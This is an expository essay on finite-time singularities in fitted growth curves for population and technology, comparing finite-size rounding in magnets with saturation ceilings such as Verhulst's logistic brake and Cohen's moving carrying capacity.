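# Finite-size effects and saturation as objections to fitting power laws to technological and knowledge growth

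## How a growth curve comes to predict a date

Money in a savings account grows exponentially. It gains the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes equally long. For a long time, world population took less and less time to double. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) reports that the population took more than sixteen centuries to grow from about 300 million to 600 million, 123 years to grow from one billion to two billion, and only 47 years to grow from two billion to four billion. Growth is called superexponential when its percentage rate rises over time, as it did here.

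When researchers fit a simple equation to superexponential growth, the fitted curve often reaches infinity on a definite date. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues got November 2026 for world population, in a 1960 paper that Open Philanthropy reads as tongue in cheek. Such a curve has a finite-time singularity, and the date is its singularity date, or tc. Both terms are mathematical and don't refer to superintelligent machines, though the shared word "singularity" causes much confusion. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg sorts the uses of "technological singularity" into nine meanings. Only one involves infinite progress, and few people, if any, find it plausible.

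Since no population is infinite, the real quantity has to leave the curve before tc. In physics, a finite-size effect occurs when a theory predicts an infinity but the actual sample is finite, so the measured curve is rounded and shifted. Saturation is the slowing of growth as a quantity nears the most its resources allow. Critics raise both as objections to fits to technology and knowledge. Judging these objections requires knowing where the date comes from, which takes a little calculus.

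### The equation and its date

Let x be the growing quantity and t the time in years. The equation is

dx/dt = a·x^(1+δ)

The left side is the speed at which x grows. The constant a scales that speed, and δ (delta) measures how strongly the size of x feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^δ.

If δ = 0, that rate is a, whatever the size of x. The solution is the exponential x = x0·e^(at), where x0 is the starting value. In this case x becomes very large but is finite at every date.

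If δ is above 0, the percentage rate rises as x rises. Collecting the x's on one side and integrating gives

1/x^δ = 1/x0^δ − a·δ·t

The right side is a straight line sloping downwards, and it hits zero at t = 1/(a·δ·x0^δ). When 1/x^δ is zero, x is infinite, so that moment is tc. Rearranging for x:

x = B/(tc − t)^m, with m = 1/δ and B = (m/a)^m

This is a power law in the time remaining before a date, tc. The exponent m sets how sharply the curve rises as tc approaches. When m = 1, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the level, and the growth is called hyperbolic.

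If x = 1 at year 0, a = 0.01 and δ = 1, then tc is year 100 and x = 100/(100 − t). The last column below shows an exponential with the same starting value and initial growth rate.

| Year | x = 100/(100 − t) | Yearly growth rate at that moment | Exponential at a steady 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 1.65 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 2.12 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 2.40 |
| 99 | 100 | 100% | 2.69 |

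Suppose a quantity takes 50 years to double, then 25 years to double again, then 12.5, and so on. Each doubling takes half the time left before year 100, so infinitely many fit into the century. The quantity only doubles in the first 50 years, and most of its growth comes in the last few years.

The third column follows a formula that holds for every curve in the family. Taking logarithms gives ln x = ln B − m·ln(tc − t), and the slope of ln x is the percentage growth rate:

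growth rate = m/(tc − t)

Twenty years before the singularity, x grows at 5% a year if m = 1 and at 10% if m = 2. The formula also gives the date from the growth rate. If a quantity really follows a curve with m = 1 and grows at 2% a year today, its singularity is 50 years away.

Johansen and Sornette point out that even weak feedback produces a date, because any positive power is enough. In the example, cutting δ to 0.1 moves tc from year 100 to year 1000, and each doubling then takes about 7% of the remaining time instead of half. Critics sometimes test only whether historical growth was exactly hyperbolic, which doesn't settle whether the curve has a date. One growth modeler objects to this in a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The comment puts δ at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, which is well below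 1 but still gives the curve a date.

The date also depends on where the curve starts. If x begins at 1.1 instead of 1, tc falls at about year 91 instead of year 100. Mathematicians call such a singularity "movable". Using rough estimates of ancient populations can therefore make the predicted date inaccurate.

### Similar curves without a date

"Power law" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. Growth like t², t³ or, in general, t^n is also a power law, but here t is the time since the start, not the time left. Its percentage growth rate is n/t, which falls over time, and it never reaches infinity on any date, however large n is.

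Both kinds of curve are solutions to the same equation, in which the growth rate of x is proportional to a power of x. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, tabulates the solutions for different strengths of feedback. If growth is proportional to x^0.999, x rises like t^1000 and has no singularity date. If it is proportional to x^1.001, x rises like 1/(tc − t)^1000 and becomes infinite at tc. An exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth. No historical dataset could distinguish 0.999 from 1.001, so the data cannot show whether growth this close to exponential has a singularity date.

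Not every superexponential curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's example is growth proportional to x·log x, which overtakes every exponential but stays finite forever. When the percentage growth rate is log x, each doubling of x adds a fixed amount to the rate, so the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum grows without limit. When the rate is x^δ, each doubling multiplies the rate by a fixed factor, so the doubling times shrink by a constant ratio, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and their sum is finite. A rising growth rate therefore implies a finite date only if it keeps rising fast enough.

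### Why people expected growth like this

The usual explanation of the feedback in population growth is that new ideas make it possible to feed more people, and a larger population is more likely to come up with the next idea. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) imagines an island whose coconuts can feed 100 people. The population stays at 100 until somebody finds a better way to farm coconuts, and then the island can feed 200. If somebody learns to fish, it can feed thousands.

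Write N for the number of people and S for the stock of science and technology. The simplest model is

dN/dt = c1·N·S

dS/dt = c2·S·N

where c1 and c2 are constants. Better technology makes the population grow faster, and a larger population makes technology grow faster. Freeze S, and N grows exponentially. Freeze N, and S does. Only the coupling produces a date. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dN/dS = c1/c2, so every unit of new technology comes with a fixed number of new people. Once both are large, S is close to (c2/c1)·N, and the first equation turns into dN/dt = c2·N². That is δ = 1, hyperbolic growth. With both constants at 0.01 and both quantities starting at 1, it is the worked example above.

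Alexander illustrates the same curve with invented round numbers. A world population of 100 million in the year 1 doubles by 1000, then again by 1500, 1750 and 1875, and reaches infinity before 2000.

The economist Michael Kremer tested this hypothesis in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model starts from the fact that one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent others from using it, and assumes that technology limits how many people can live. The model predicts that over most of history the growth rate of population was proportional to its size, and Kremer's data support this. He also compared societies that had no possible technological contact with one another, and found that those that began with more people had faster technological change and faster population growth. This second test is arguably more persuasive because it checks the mechanism without relying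 on the shape of one long, poorly measured curve.

The weaker part of the model is the second equation, in which doubling the stock of technology doubles what each person adds to it. Economists often assume the reverse, that good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Sandberg reports that even Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who made the technological singularity famous, found it hard to justify theoretically why knowledge should grow in proportion to a power of itself greater than 1.

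Growth still reaches a singularity at a finite date even if existing technology doesn't help inventors at all, so that dS/dt = c2·N. The same division then shows that S grows only as the square root of N, so dN/dt is proportional to N^1.5. That gives δ = 1/2 and m = 2, which makes the date later. Making ideas progressively harder to find lowers δ further but doesn't bring it to zero. Holding N fixed does remove the singularity, because S then grows linearly. The prediction therefore depends on the assumption that more technology keeps producing more people, or more of whatever else has ideas.

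A good fit doesn't confirm this explanation, because other explanations lead to the same curve. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive hyperbolic population growth by assuming that growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, which rises as N². This is an odd demographic assumption, since a country with twice the people doesn't have four times the couples, but the solution has the same form as Kremer's. For GDP, they assume growth proportional to GDP times population, with population proportional to the square root of GDP. This gives δ = 1/2 again, and m = 2.

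### The phase-transition proposal

A more speculative proposal takes the shape of the curve from physics. Near a phase transition, such as a heated magnet losing its magnetism, certain measurable quantities follow a power law as the temperature approaches a critical value. The proposal replaces temperature with time and the critical temperature with tc. Knowledge about the world, the level of technology and the interdependence of far-apart people would then all grow towards infinity as time approaches tc. Technology is measured by volume, so building another copy of an existing machine raises its level. Interdependence corresponds to correlation length in physics, which is roughly the distance over which one part of a material still noticeably influences another.

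None of this yields a date until somebody decides what to count. A headcount no longer works, since population left its hyperbolic path in the 1960s, at about the time computers began to spread. So the proposal keeps the two people-and-ideas equations and replaces N with a broader "science-producing power", to which both people and machines contribute. The candidate measures, for that power or for knowledge itself, are:

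- total computing power, with human brains and computers added together at some rate of exchange
- the number of scientists, plus the computing power that science uses
- the hours that people and computers spend on science
- published papers, plus written code
- all available data, from books to the internet

No one knows the right exchange rate between people and computers in the first of these. One suggestion is to estimate it from the fit, and that a person might count for about as much as a smartphone, since most of what a brain does adds nothing to knowledge.

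Adding the computing power of brains to that of computers can also mislead. Suppose the human part is large and grows at 1% a year, while the machine part is small and grows at 40%. The growth rate of the sum starts near 1% and climbs for decades towards 40% as the machine part comes to dominate. A sum of two exponentials never reaches a singularity, although on a chart this rise looks like the run-up to one. The product of two exponentials is just another exponential, so multiplying computing power per dollar by spending on chips doesn't produce a singularity either if both grow exponentially. A singularity at a particular date would require the machines to speed up their own growth.

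The proposal's author gave two warnings about the exercise, the first about cherry-picking. With many possible measures and a limited run of data for each, anyone who keeps looking will find something that fits a power law. A half-joking essay, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, shows how easily this happens. It fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress, including test scores, the price of running models and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour. Only the paper count supported a finite date, in 2034. A straight line fitted the other four measures better, and without the paper count the date moved to the edge of the search range. The essay admits all this, but a less candid author could have published only the paper-count fit.

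The second warning is early saturation. A sensible measure can fit a power law closely but level off soon afterwards, ending the power-law growth long before the predicted date, tc.

### The objection in its simplest form

The fitted curve goes to infinity at tc, but no population, stock of machines or body of written knowledge can be infinite. The real quantity must therefore fall below the curve before tc, so the curve is wrong about the date it was supposed to predict.

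Defenders of these fits accept nearly all of this. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations", and Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real infinity. They reply that a curve that is wrong at tc can still be right for a long way before it. Sandberg compares such models to Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which both contain infinities but are useful everywhere else. This defence works only if limits slow growth late, and the equation can't show that they do. Bellina and colleagues note that simple models of this kind contain no term for any outside limit, so the singularity date they produce has practically nothing to do with when growth will slow.

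## Finite-size effects in physics and what carries over to growth

Physicists can calculate how close a magnet gets to a predicted infinity before its finite size makes it deviate from the curve. They can do this from the magnet's size and two exponents, without first observing the slowdown. If growth worked the same way, a fitted singularity date would come with an estimate of how many years before that date the growth should falter.

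The standard example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet. It is a grid of "spins", each of which points up or down. Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, and heat flips them at random. On an infinite two-dimensional grid, most spins agree when it is cold, which makes the whole grid magnetic. At the critical temperature, Tc, the magnetism disappears. (Tc is a temperature, while tc is still a date.)

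The correlation length, ξ (xi), and the susceptibility, χ (chi), both become infinite at Tc. The correlation length measures how far one spin's influence reaches, and the susceptibility measures how strongly the grid's magnetism responds to a weak outside field. They rise together because large patches of aligned spins form near Tc, and a weak field can flip a whole patch at once.

### From size to rounding

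Let u be the distance from Tc as a fraction of Tc, so u = |T − Tc|/Tc. Near the critical point of an infinite grid,

ξ ∝ u^(−ν)

χ ∝ u^(−γ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the exponents ν (nu) and γ (gamma) set how steeply each quantity rises. The formula for χ has the same form as the power law towards a date, with temperature in place of time and γ in place of m.

Now suppose the grid has only L spins along each side. Far from Tc, the patches are much smaller than the grid, and its edges make almost no difference. Closer to Tc the patches grow, until ξ reaches L. They can't get any bigger than the grid, so the susceptibility stops climbing there. Setting ξ equal to L in the formula for ξ gives the distance from Tc at which this happens:

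u ∝ L^(−1/ν)

This is the rounding width. Putting that value of u into the formula for χ gives the height of the peak:

χ(max) ∝ L^(γ/ν)

The peak is also shifted from the true Tc by a distance that shrinks as L^(−1/ν). *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011) derives all three results this way. Kenna and Berche (2024), in *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension*, define the rounding as the width of the peak at half its height. They add that special boundary conditions can change the shift's exponent from its usual value in the two-dimensional Ising model.

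For the two-dimensional Ising model, ν = 1 and γ = 7/4. The table compares three grids, taking the smallest as the unit.

| Spins along each side (L) | Rounding width | Peak height |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1/10 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 1/100 | 3,162 |

Increasing L from 10 to 100 makes the rounded region ten times narrower and raises the peak by a factor of 10^(7/4), or about 56.

A demanding test of this is to plot the susceptibility curves of grids of several sizes together, with each grid's distance from Tc multiplied by L^(1/ν) and its susceptibility divided by L^(γ/ν). If the theory is right, the curves should coincide. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* does this with simulated grids, and the curves almost coincide near Tc. Further away, the curves for the smaller grids deviate, as expected of a theory that only applies near the critical point.

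A ring of N spins is a simpler case that shows how late a system's size begins to matter. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) gives an exact formula for the ring's magnetism, which is that of an infinite chain multiplied by tanh(N/2ξ), where ξ is the correlation length. The factor is 0.995 when the ring is six correlation lengths around, 0.76 at two and 0.46 at one. Defenders of growth fits need growth to behave the same way, with the idealised curve staying nearly exact for a long way and then failing quickly.

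### Why a true divergence needs an infinite system

Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, explains why no property of a finite magnet can become infinite at Tc. To calculate a magnet's properties, physicists add up one term for every possible arrangement of its spins. A 10-by-10 grid has 2^100 arrangements, or about 10^30. Each term is positive and changes smoothly with temperature. A finite sum of such terms is also positive and smooth, so its logarithm, from which the magnet's properties follow, is smooth too. A jump or an infinity can therefore appear only if the number of terms is infinite.

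The difference hardly matters for everyday materials. A magnetic film one centimetre across has tens of millions of atoms along each side, so with ν = 1 its rounding would cover less than about a ten-millionth of Tc, too little to notice. In a simulated grid of 100 spins a side, the rounding is easy to see.

Philosophers of physics disagree about whether a rounded peak is a phase transition. Robert Batterman holds that transitions in nature are real discontinuities, and that explaining them requires the mathematics of infinite systems even though every real system is finite. Lavis and colleagues think that real transitions are very steep but smooth. They call a finite system's peak an "incipient singularity" if, as the system gets larger, the peak converges on a point where the infinite system has a singularity. Checking this requires comparing systems of increasing size. A peak in one small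 system isn't enough, because many smooth curves have a bump that would stay the same in a system a thousand times larger.

### The rounding argument for population

Johansen and Sornette use finite-size effects to defend a singularity date for world population. They fitted an accelerating curve with added oscillations to about two thousand years of data and got a date of 2052 ± 10. They knew that population growth had already slowed after peaking at 2.1% a year around 1970. They answer that 1970 is only about 80 years before the predicted date, or 4% of the period they studied, and that a real transition rounded off by finite size and friction would show this kind of early slowdown. They therefore read the slowdown as a sign that humanity has entered the transition.

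They also argue that no new technology of the familiar kind can prevent the singularity, because innovation is part of the feedback that makes the curve accelerate toward it.

Their example of rounding is a coin spinning on a table. As the coin settles, it rolls around its rim faster and faster, and in the idealised equations it completes infinitely many turns in a finite time. A real coin speeds up until air drag and contact with the table stop it abruptly. It completes only a finite number of turns, but it comes to rest at about the time the equations give.

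The coin is in one way a better comparison than the magnet, because it changes over time, as a population does. The theory of the magnet describes a material in equilibrium at a temperature the experimenter chooses. But unlike a population's history, the coin experiment can be repeated with another coin or on another table to see whether the motion leaves the idealised curve at a different point. The comparison also depends on how late the limit sets in, because a coin that stopped speeding up long before it came to rest would be poor evidence for the idealised equations.

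The 4% figure depends on where the record starts, and so does whether 80 years counts as late. Johansen and Sornette also ran their fit on data beginning in 1500, and for that record 80 years is about 15% of the time up to 2052. For a record beginning in 10,000 BCE, it is less than 1%. This problem doesn't arise for a magnet because temperature, unlike the calendar, has a natural zero, and u is a fraction of Tc itself.

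Those 80 years also include the most remarkable part of the curve. With tc = 2052 and m = 1.35, the typical exponent in the fits, the formula m/(tc − t) gives population growth of about 1.6% a year in 1970, 2.3% in 1993 and 6% in 2030. Actual growth was 2.1% in 1970, and it averaged about 1.5% a year between 1987 and 1999, as population rose from five billion to six billion. Growth was therefore faster than the curve implies in 1970 and much slower within a quarter of a century. Finite-size rounding can explain the later shortfall, but the fit relies on its added oscillations to explain the earlier excess.

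### What plays the part of L?

In the magnet, the size L determines all the finite-size effects. Johansen and Sornette don't say what the corresponding size is for humanity, and it isn't easy to find one.

Population can't play the role of system size in a growth model. A magnet's size stays fixed while the temperature changes, whereas population is the quantity that is supposed to become infinite. The Earth's carrying capacity, meaning the number of people it can support, doesn't work either, because Johansen and Sornette derive their singularity by assuming that technology raises this capacity as population grows. If the capacity is fixed, their equation produces an ordinary S-shaped curve with no singularity. One could add a final limit that technology can't raise, but that would cap population directly, and the slowdown would be saturation rather than a finite-size effect.

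The closest match to system size in physics would be the size of the connected world. In the phase-transition proposal, the interdependence of distant people corresponds to the correlation length, so rounding would begin once ideas and goods travelled freely around the whole planet. This analogy has the right structure, but the usual explanation of hyperbolic growth contains no distances. In the model with people and ideas, everyone draws on one shared stock of technology, which amounts to assuming that every idea reaches everybody at once. The model therefore has no correlation length that could grow to the size of the world. Someone would have to build a model in which ideas spread through space and work out its exponents before L^(−1/ν) could give a number of years.

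Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, looks for the limit at the other end of the scale. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth time (one divided by the growth rate) equals the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity, so it keeps shrinking. Yakovenko suggests that the pattern breaks down when this time becomes comparable to a human life span. The analogy is with turbulence, where the same pattern of motion repeats at smaller and smaller scales until the fluid's viscosity smooths it out.

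To describe the rounding, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with

N = C/√((tc − t)² + τ²)

where N is population, C is a constant and τ (tau) is a cutoff time. When tc is much more than τ years away, τ hardly matters and the curve is the familiar hyperbola. At tc, population reaches C/τ and then falls as steeply as it rose. The fit to data since 1700 gives tc = 2030 and τ = 32 years. The growth time on this curve never drops below 2τ, or 64 years, which is indeed about a lifetime.

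This is the most concrete of the three proposals. Someone in 1960 could have subtracted a lifetime of 64 years from von Foerster's date of 2026 and predicted a slowdown around 1962, not far from the actual peak in growth around 1970. But nobody is known to have made that forecast. Yakovenko got the 32 years by fitting population figures that already included the slowdown, and the match with a lifetime came afterwards. By contrast, a physicist who knows L and ν can predict how the rounding changes from one magnet to the next before measuring it.

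The formula fits the level of population better than its growth rate. It implies that growth peaked in 1998 at 1.6% a year (1/64), nearly three decades later and noticeably lower than the peak that Johansen and Sornette report. "Finite-size effect" is also a loose name here, because a lifetime sets a minimum time rather than a maximum size. A lifetime is more like the spacing between neighbouring spins in the magnet than the magnet's size, L.

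### The choice of rounding changes the date

The dates and futures a hyperbola predicts depend on how it is rounded. The physicist Sergei Kapitza rounded the number of people added each year, which peaks at tc, after which population levels off at a high plateau. Yakovenko rounds the population itself, which peaks at tc and then declines. Both curves look like the same hyperbola well before tc.

Kapitza first put tc around 2007 and later moved it to 2000. Yakovenko rejects both dates because a hyperbola is a straight line on a plot of 1/N against time, and that line reaches zero in 2030. This is a reasonable argument against Kapitza's curve, but Yakovenko's own date also depends on how the curve is rounded. With the square-root formula, 1/N always lies above the straight line, so the line must pass slightly below the data and reaches zero earlier than a line fitted through them. Yakovenko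 finds that 2040 and 2050, two of the dates that Johansen and Sornette tried, can't match the figures after 2000 for any value of τ. This rules out those dates only for one way of rounding the curve, and another might allow them.

With magnets, the collapse of many curves onto one would show which shape is right. World history supplies only one curve, so this test can't be used there. It also supplies only one gap between tc and the peak in growth, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from rounding and how much from shift.

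The isolated regions that Kremer compared, which Johansen and Sornette also mention, are the nearest thing to a set of systems of different sizes. They are Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The comparison supports the feedback but doesn't show whether growth would round off near a singularity. To test that, several regions would have had to approach their own singularities, so that one could check whether the larger ones followed the curve for longer. Contact joined the regions into one system before that could happen.

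### Reading the date as a change of regime

Johansen and Sornette's explanation is hard to refute because they can count faster population growth as following the curve and attribute any slowdown to finite size rounding it. Without a value for L, they couldn't say in advance how wide the rounding should be, so a slowdown that started in 1900 or in 2040 would have fitted their explanation equally well. Finite-size scaling in magnets, by contrast, can be refuted, because it would be wrong if large grids had peaks as wide as those of small grids.

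The best reply is to treat tc as a rough estimate of when the growth equation stops holding, not as a forecast that the level will become infinite. Johansen and Sornette write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". A regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces growth, after which the old equation no longer applies.

*Financial bubbles* (2014) illustrates this with a population that starts out growing at 2% a year. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the population would reach infinity in 69.3 years. Something certainly has to change by then, but the paper's further claim that the change will come only "slightly" before needs evidence. For world population, the change came about 80 years before Johansen and Sornette's date for the singularity.

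The regime-change reading is most developed in finance, where Sornette and others apply it to bubbles in asset prices. *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2011) treats tc as the time when a bubble ends, which may happen through a crash or a smooth transition. The model doesn't describe what follows. The price stays finite at tc, and only its rate of increase can become infinite. Sornette and colleagues exclude fits in which the price itself becomes infinite because they consider them unrealistic. In the population fit, the population itself becomes infinite, so it needs rounding that the bubble model's price does not.

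Finance also has many bubbles, so forecasters can publish dates for new ones and record how often they are right. World population is a single case and doesn't allow such repeated tests. Sornette and colleagues cite a count of 49 exceptional market falls, of which 25 followed a speculative bubble and 22 came from outside shocks. That count classifies crashes after they happen, so it doesn't show how often a fitted date was correct.

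In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, an essay about forecasting AI, Runchey presents the testability of Sornette's model as a strength. Anyone who fits the model commits to a range of dates, and the model has failed if the range passes without a regime change. This answers the charge that the theory can't be wrong, provided that the forecaster also says beforehand what would count as a regime change. A sharp fall in a share price is easy to recognise, but the possibilities Johansen and Sornette offer for humanity include a severe recession, a smooth move to an ecologically balanced society built on knowledge, and the settlement of other planets followed by a new acceleration. Someone could plausibly claim that at least one such change had begun in almost any century.

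For population, a regime change has arguably already happened. Under the old equation, growth sped up as the number of people rose, but since about 1970 growth has slowed while the number of people has kept rising. If that was the regime change, the predicted range of 2042 to 2062 missed it by at least 70 years. Otherwise, supporters of the prediction have to say what else will change. Johansen and Sornette avoid this choice by describing one long transition that began around 1970, but a window of nearly a century is a much weaker prediction than ten years either side of 2052.

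Yakovenko's version is easier to test because it specifies the shape of the rounding as well as the date. It predicts that world population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. Yakovenko uses a World Bank figure of 8.06 billion for 2023, only about 170 million below that peak. If population is well above 8.23 billion in the 2030s, this way of rounding the hyperbola is wrong.

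## Ceilings on the level a quantity can reach

Saturation is a more direct objection than finite-size rounding, because it needs no analogy with magnets. It assumes only that x has a ceiling, K, the highest level it can reach. The standard equation for this is nearly two centuries old. Thomas Malthus had assumed that an unchecked population grows by a constant percentage, r. In 1838, as the magazine Nautilus recounts, the Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst added a factor that acts as a brake:

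dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

When x is 1% of K, the factor in brackets is 0.99, and growth is almost exponential. At half of K the brake has halved the percentage growth rate, and at K growth stops. The solution is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

x = K/(1 + (K/x0 − 1)·e^(−rt))

The curve levels off gradually. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) puts it within 5% of its ceiling at a time 3/r after the midpoint, which is 300 years if r is 1% per year.

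Percentage growth on a logistic curve is highest at the start and falls from then on, so the curve can't describe world population before 1970, when percentage growth was rising. Verhulst assumed that a larger population grows more slowly because it has less left to share, while von Foerster assumed that it grows faster because more people are better at producing resources. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, get both behaviors from one equation, in which the percentage growth rate is proportional to e^(cx), where x is the population. The result is close to a logistic curve if c is slightly negative and close to a hyperbola if c is slightly positive, but neither approximation includes both the acceleration and the ceiling.

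### The same brake on a hyperbola

To get both, multiply hyperbolic growth by Verhulst's factor:

dx/dt = a·x²·(1 − x/K)

The percentage growth rate is now a·x·(1 − x/K). It rises until x is half of K, where it equals a·K/4, and then falls to zero. If x = 1 at year 0, integrating gives

a·t = 1 − 1/x + (1/K)·ln[x(K − 1)/(K − x)]

Without the logarithm, this is the ordinary hyperbola. The logarithm is the delay that the ceiling causes. The table uses a = 0.01, as in the earlier worked example, so the curve without a ceiling reaches infinity in year 100.

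| Year | No ceiling | K = 100 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.97 | 1.77 |
| 75 | 4 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| 100 | infinite | 27.6 | 4.8 |
| 110 | none | 99.8 | 6.1 |

In year 100 the level is 4.8 if the ceiling K is 10 and 27.6 if K is 100, so the uncapped curve is useless for forecasting the level. But it forecasts surprisingly well when percentage growth will peak, which happens in year 102.0 if K is 10 and year 102.6 if K is 100.

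The height of a ceiling has little effect on timing only when the growth has a singularity date. On a logistic curve with r = 1%, raising K from 10 to 100 moves the midpoint from year 220 to year 460, because exponential growth takes 230 years to rise tenfold from any level. The uncapped hyperbola takes nine years to go from 10 to 100, and less than one year to go from 100 to 1,000. With hyperbolic growth, someone who gets K wrong by a factor of ten will therefore be badly wrong about the eventual level but only slightly wrong about the date.

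The close agreement between 102.0 and 102.6 is partly luck. Without a ceiling, x would reach 5, half of the lower ceiling, in year 80, and 50, half of the higher one, in year 98. The brake delays the first date by 22 years and the second by less than five, which happens to bring them close together. For any ceiling of 8 or more, the peak falls between years 99 and 105. If K is 4, it comes in year 77, and if K is 2, growth slows from the start. So the rule works only if the quantity is well below its ceiling when the record begins.

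It also matters what counts as a slowdown, because a low ceiling holds growth below the uncapped curve long before it makes percentage growth fall. With K = 10, percentage growth keeps rising until year 102, but in year 75 it is 2%, compared with 4% on the uncapped curve. The level is 10% below the uncapped curve by year 46, or by year 84 with K = 100.

### Brakes that act early or late

Verhulst's factor assumes that scarcity rises in proportion to x, so at a tenth of the ceiling it reduces growth by a tenth. The relationship need not be proportional. Replacing x/K with a power of x/K makes growth slow earlier or later without changing the ceiling. These are the results for K = 100.

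| Brake | Growth lost at a tenth of the ceiling | Year percentage growth peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − (x/K)^(1/4) | 56% | 170 |
| 1 − x/K | 10% | 103 |
| 1 − (x/K)² | 1% | 99 |

The fourth-root brake moves the peak by about 67 years. It also lowers growth by almost a third in the first year, so a fit to the early data would give a singularity date well after year 100. The example still shows that the timing depends on the shape of the brake as much as on the height of the ceiling, and someone who says only that "growth must saturate" leaves that shape unspecified.

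*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests subtracting a small multiple of the square of the growth term, which gives the squared brake. This is a natural extension of Verhulst's equation, but it assumes without argument that the brake takes effect late.

The shape of the growth curve depends on how scarcity affects the people or machines doing the growing. Farmers who take the best land first get poorer soil with each field they add, so their growth slows early. Adding goods to a warehouse is about as easy when it is half full as when it is a tenth full, so growth there can continue unslowed until space runs short. Technology can also delay the slowdown by raising the number of people the Earth can support at a given time, even if some final limit does not change.

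*A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014) applies this last explanation to the human population. The capped hyperbola above has no explicit solution for the exponents that fit population best, so Taagepera built a different formula that starts as a power law in the time remaining before a fixed date and ends at a plateau. Fitted to estimates since the year 400, it levels off at 10.2 billion. On this curve, population takes 120 years to rise from 10% to 25% of its ceiling but only 26 years to rise from 75% to 90%. A logistic curve takes the same time for both. On the capped hyperbola, the first rise takes about five times as long as the second.

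In Taagepera's account, population growth stops so suddenly because technology keeps raising the current carrying capacity until it is close to the final one. The model puts the current capacity at 1.5 times the population in the year 400 and 2.26 times around 1920, after which the ratio falls towards 1. These ratios are calculated from the model's equations, not measured from farmland or food, so they show that a limit that takes effect late is consistent with the population record, but not that such a limit actually slowed growth. Taagepera acknowledges that the formula imposes a ceiling but does not explain what slows growth, and that the causes in recent decades have included higher living standards and contraception.

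### Ceilings that move

In 1924 the American biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to world population and got a ceiling of 2 billion, which the population passed almost at once. Taagepera notes that their model was purely biological and left out technology. If people can use technology to raise the ceiling, continued growth depends on whether they can raise it fast enough.

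The demographer Joel Cohen set out a simple version in 1995. Population P grows at a rate proportional to P·(K − P), and every additional person raises K by c places. DASIL, a teaching site at Grinnell College, offers the equations as a spreadsheet. Suppose there is one billion people and room for two. The outcome depends on c:

| Places added by each extra person (c) | What happens to population |
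|---|---|
| 0.5 | levels off at 3 billion |
| 0.9 | levels off at 11 billion |
| 0.99 | levels off at 101 billion |
| 1 | grows exponentially |
| more than 1 | reaches infinity at a finite date |

When c is below 1, each new person uses up more room than they create, so the gap eventually closes. When c is exactly 1, the gap stays constant. When c is above 1, the gap widens as population rises, which speeds up growth further and brings back the singularity. If c is just below 1, a modest change in the estimate of how much each person contributes greatly changes the estimated ceiling.

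DASIL considers a value of c between 0 and 1 the most realistic. Cohen himself lets c fall from above 1 to below it as population rises, so growth accelerates for centuries and then levels off without any outside event causing the change. Taagepera reports that Cohen's illustration stays within 25% of most historical estimates and ends at 17 billion people. A good objection is that the model has room for five or six times the actual population between 1550 and 1800. A population growing at 2% a year can multiply sixfold in 90 years, so it's hard to see why it stayed so far below the limit for so long.

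Cohen's model also doesn't let a ceiling fall once people have raised it. Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, adds consumption costs that rise faster than population, so at large numbers each extra person can reduce the room available. Zaccone and Trachenko consider an extreme case in which a ceiling of 2 billion starts to act on today's population. Verhulst's factor would then be negative, and under their equation the population would halve by 2064. The calculation isn't evidence that such a ceiling exists, and they think the Earth's carrying capacity hasn't affected population growth since at least the industrial revolution.

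Johansen and Sornette derive their singularity from the same kind of equation as Cohen's, with growth proportional to p·(K − p), where p is population and K is its ceiling. They assume that K is proportional to p^δ, with δ greater than 1. K then grows faster than p, so K − p is soon almost equal to K and growth becomes proportional to p^(1+δ), which restores the singularity.

This carrying-capacity argument doesn't support the curve that Johansen and Sornette fitted. Their typical exponent, m = 1.35, corresponds to a δ of about 0.74. A ceiling proportional to p^0.74 rises more slowly than population, so population would eventually reach the ceiling and stop growing. Johansen and Sornette also derive a singularity from coupled equations for population, capital and technology, which don't depend on this assumption about the ceiling.

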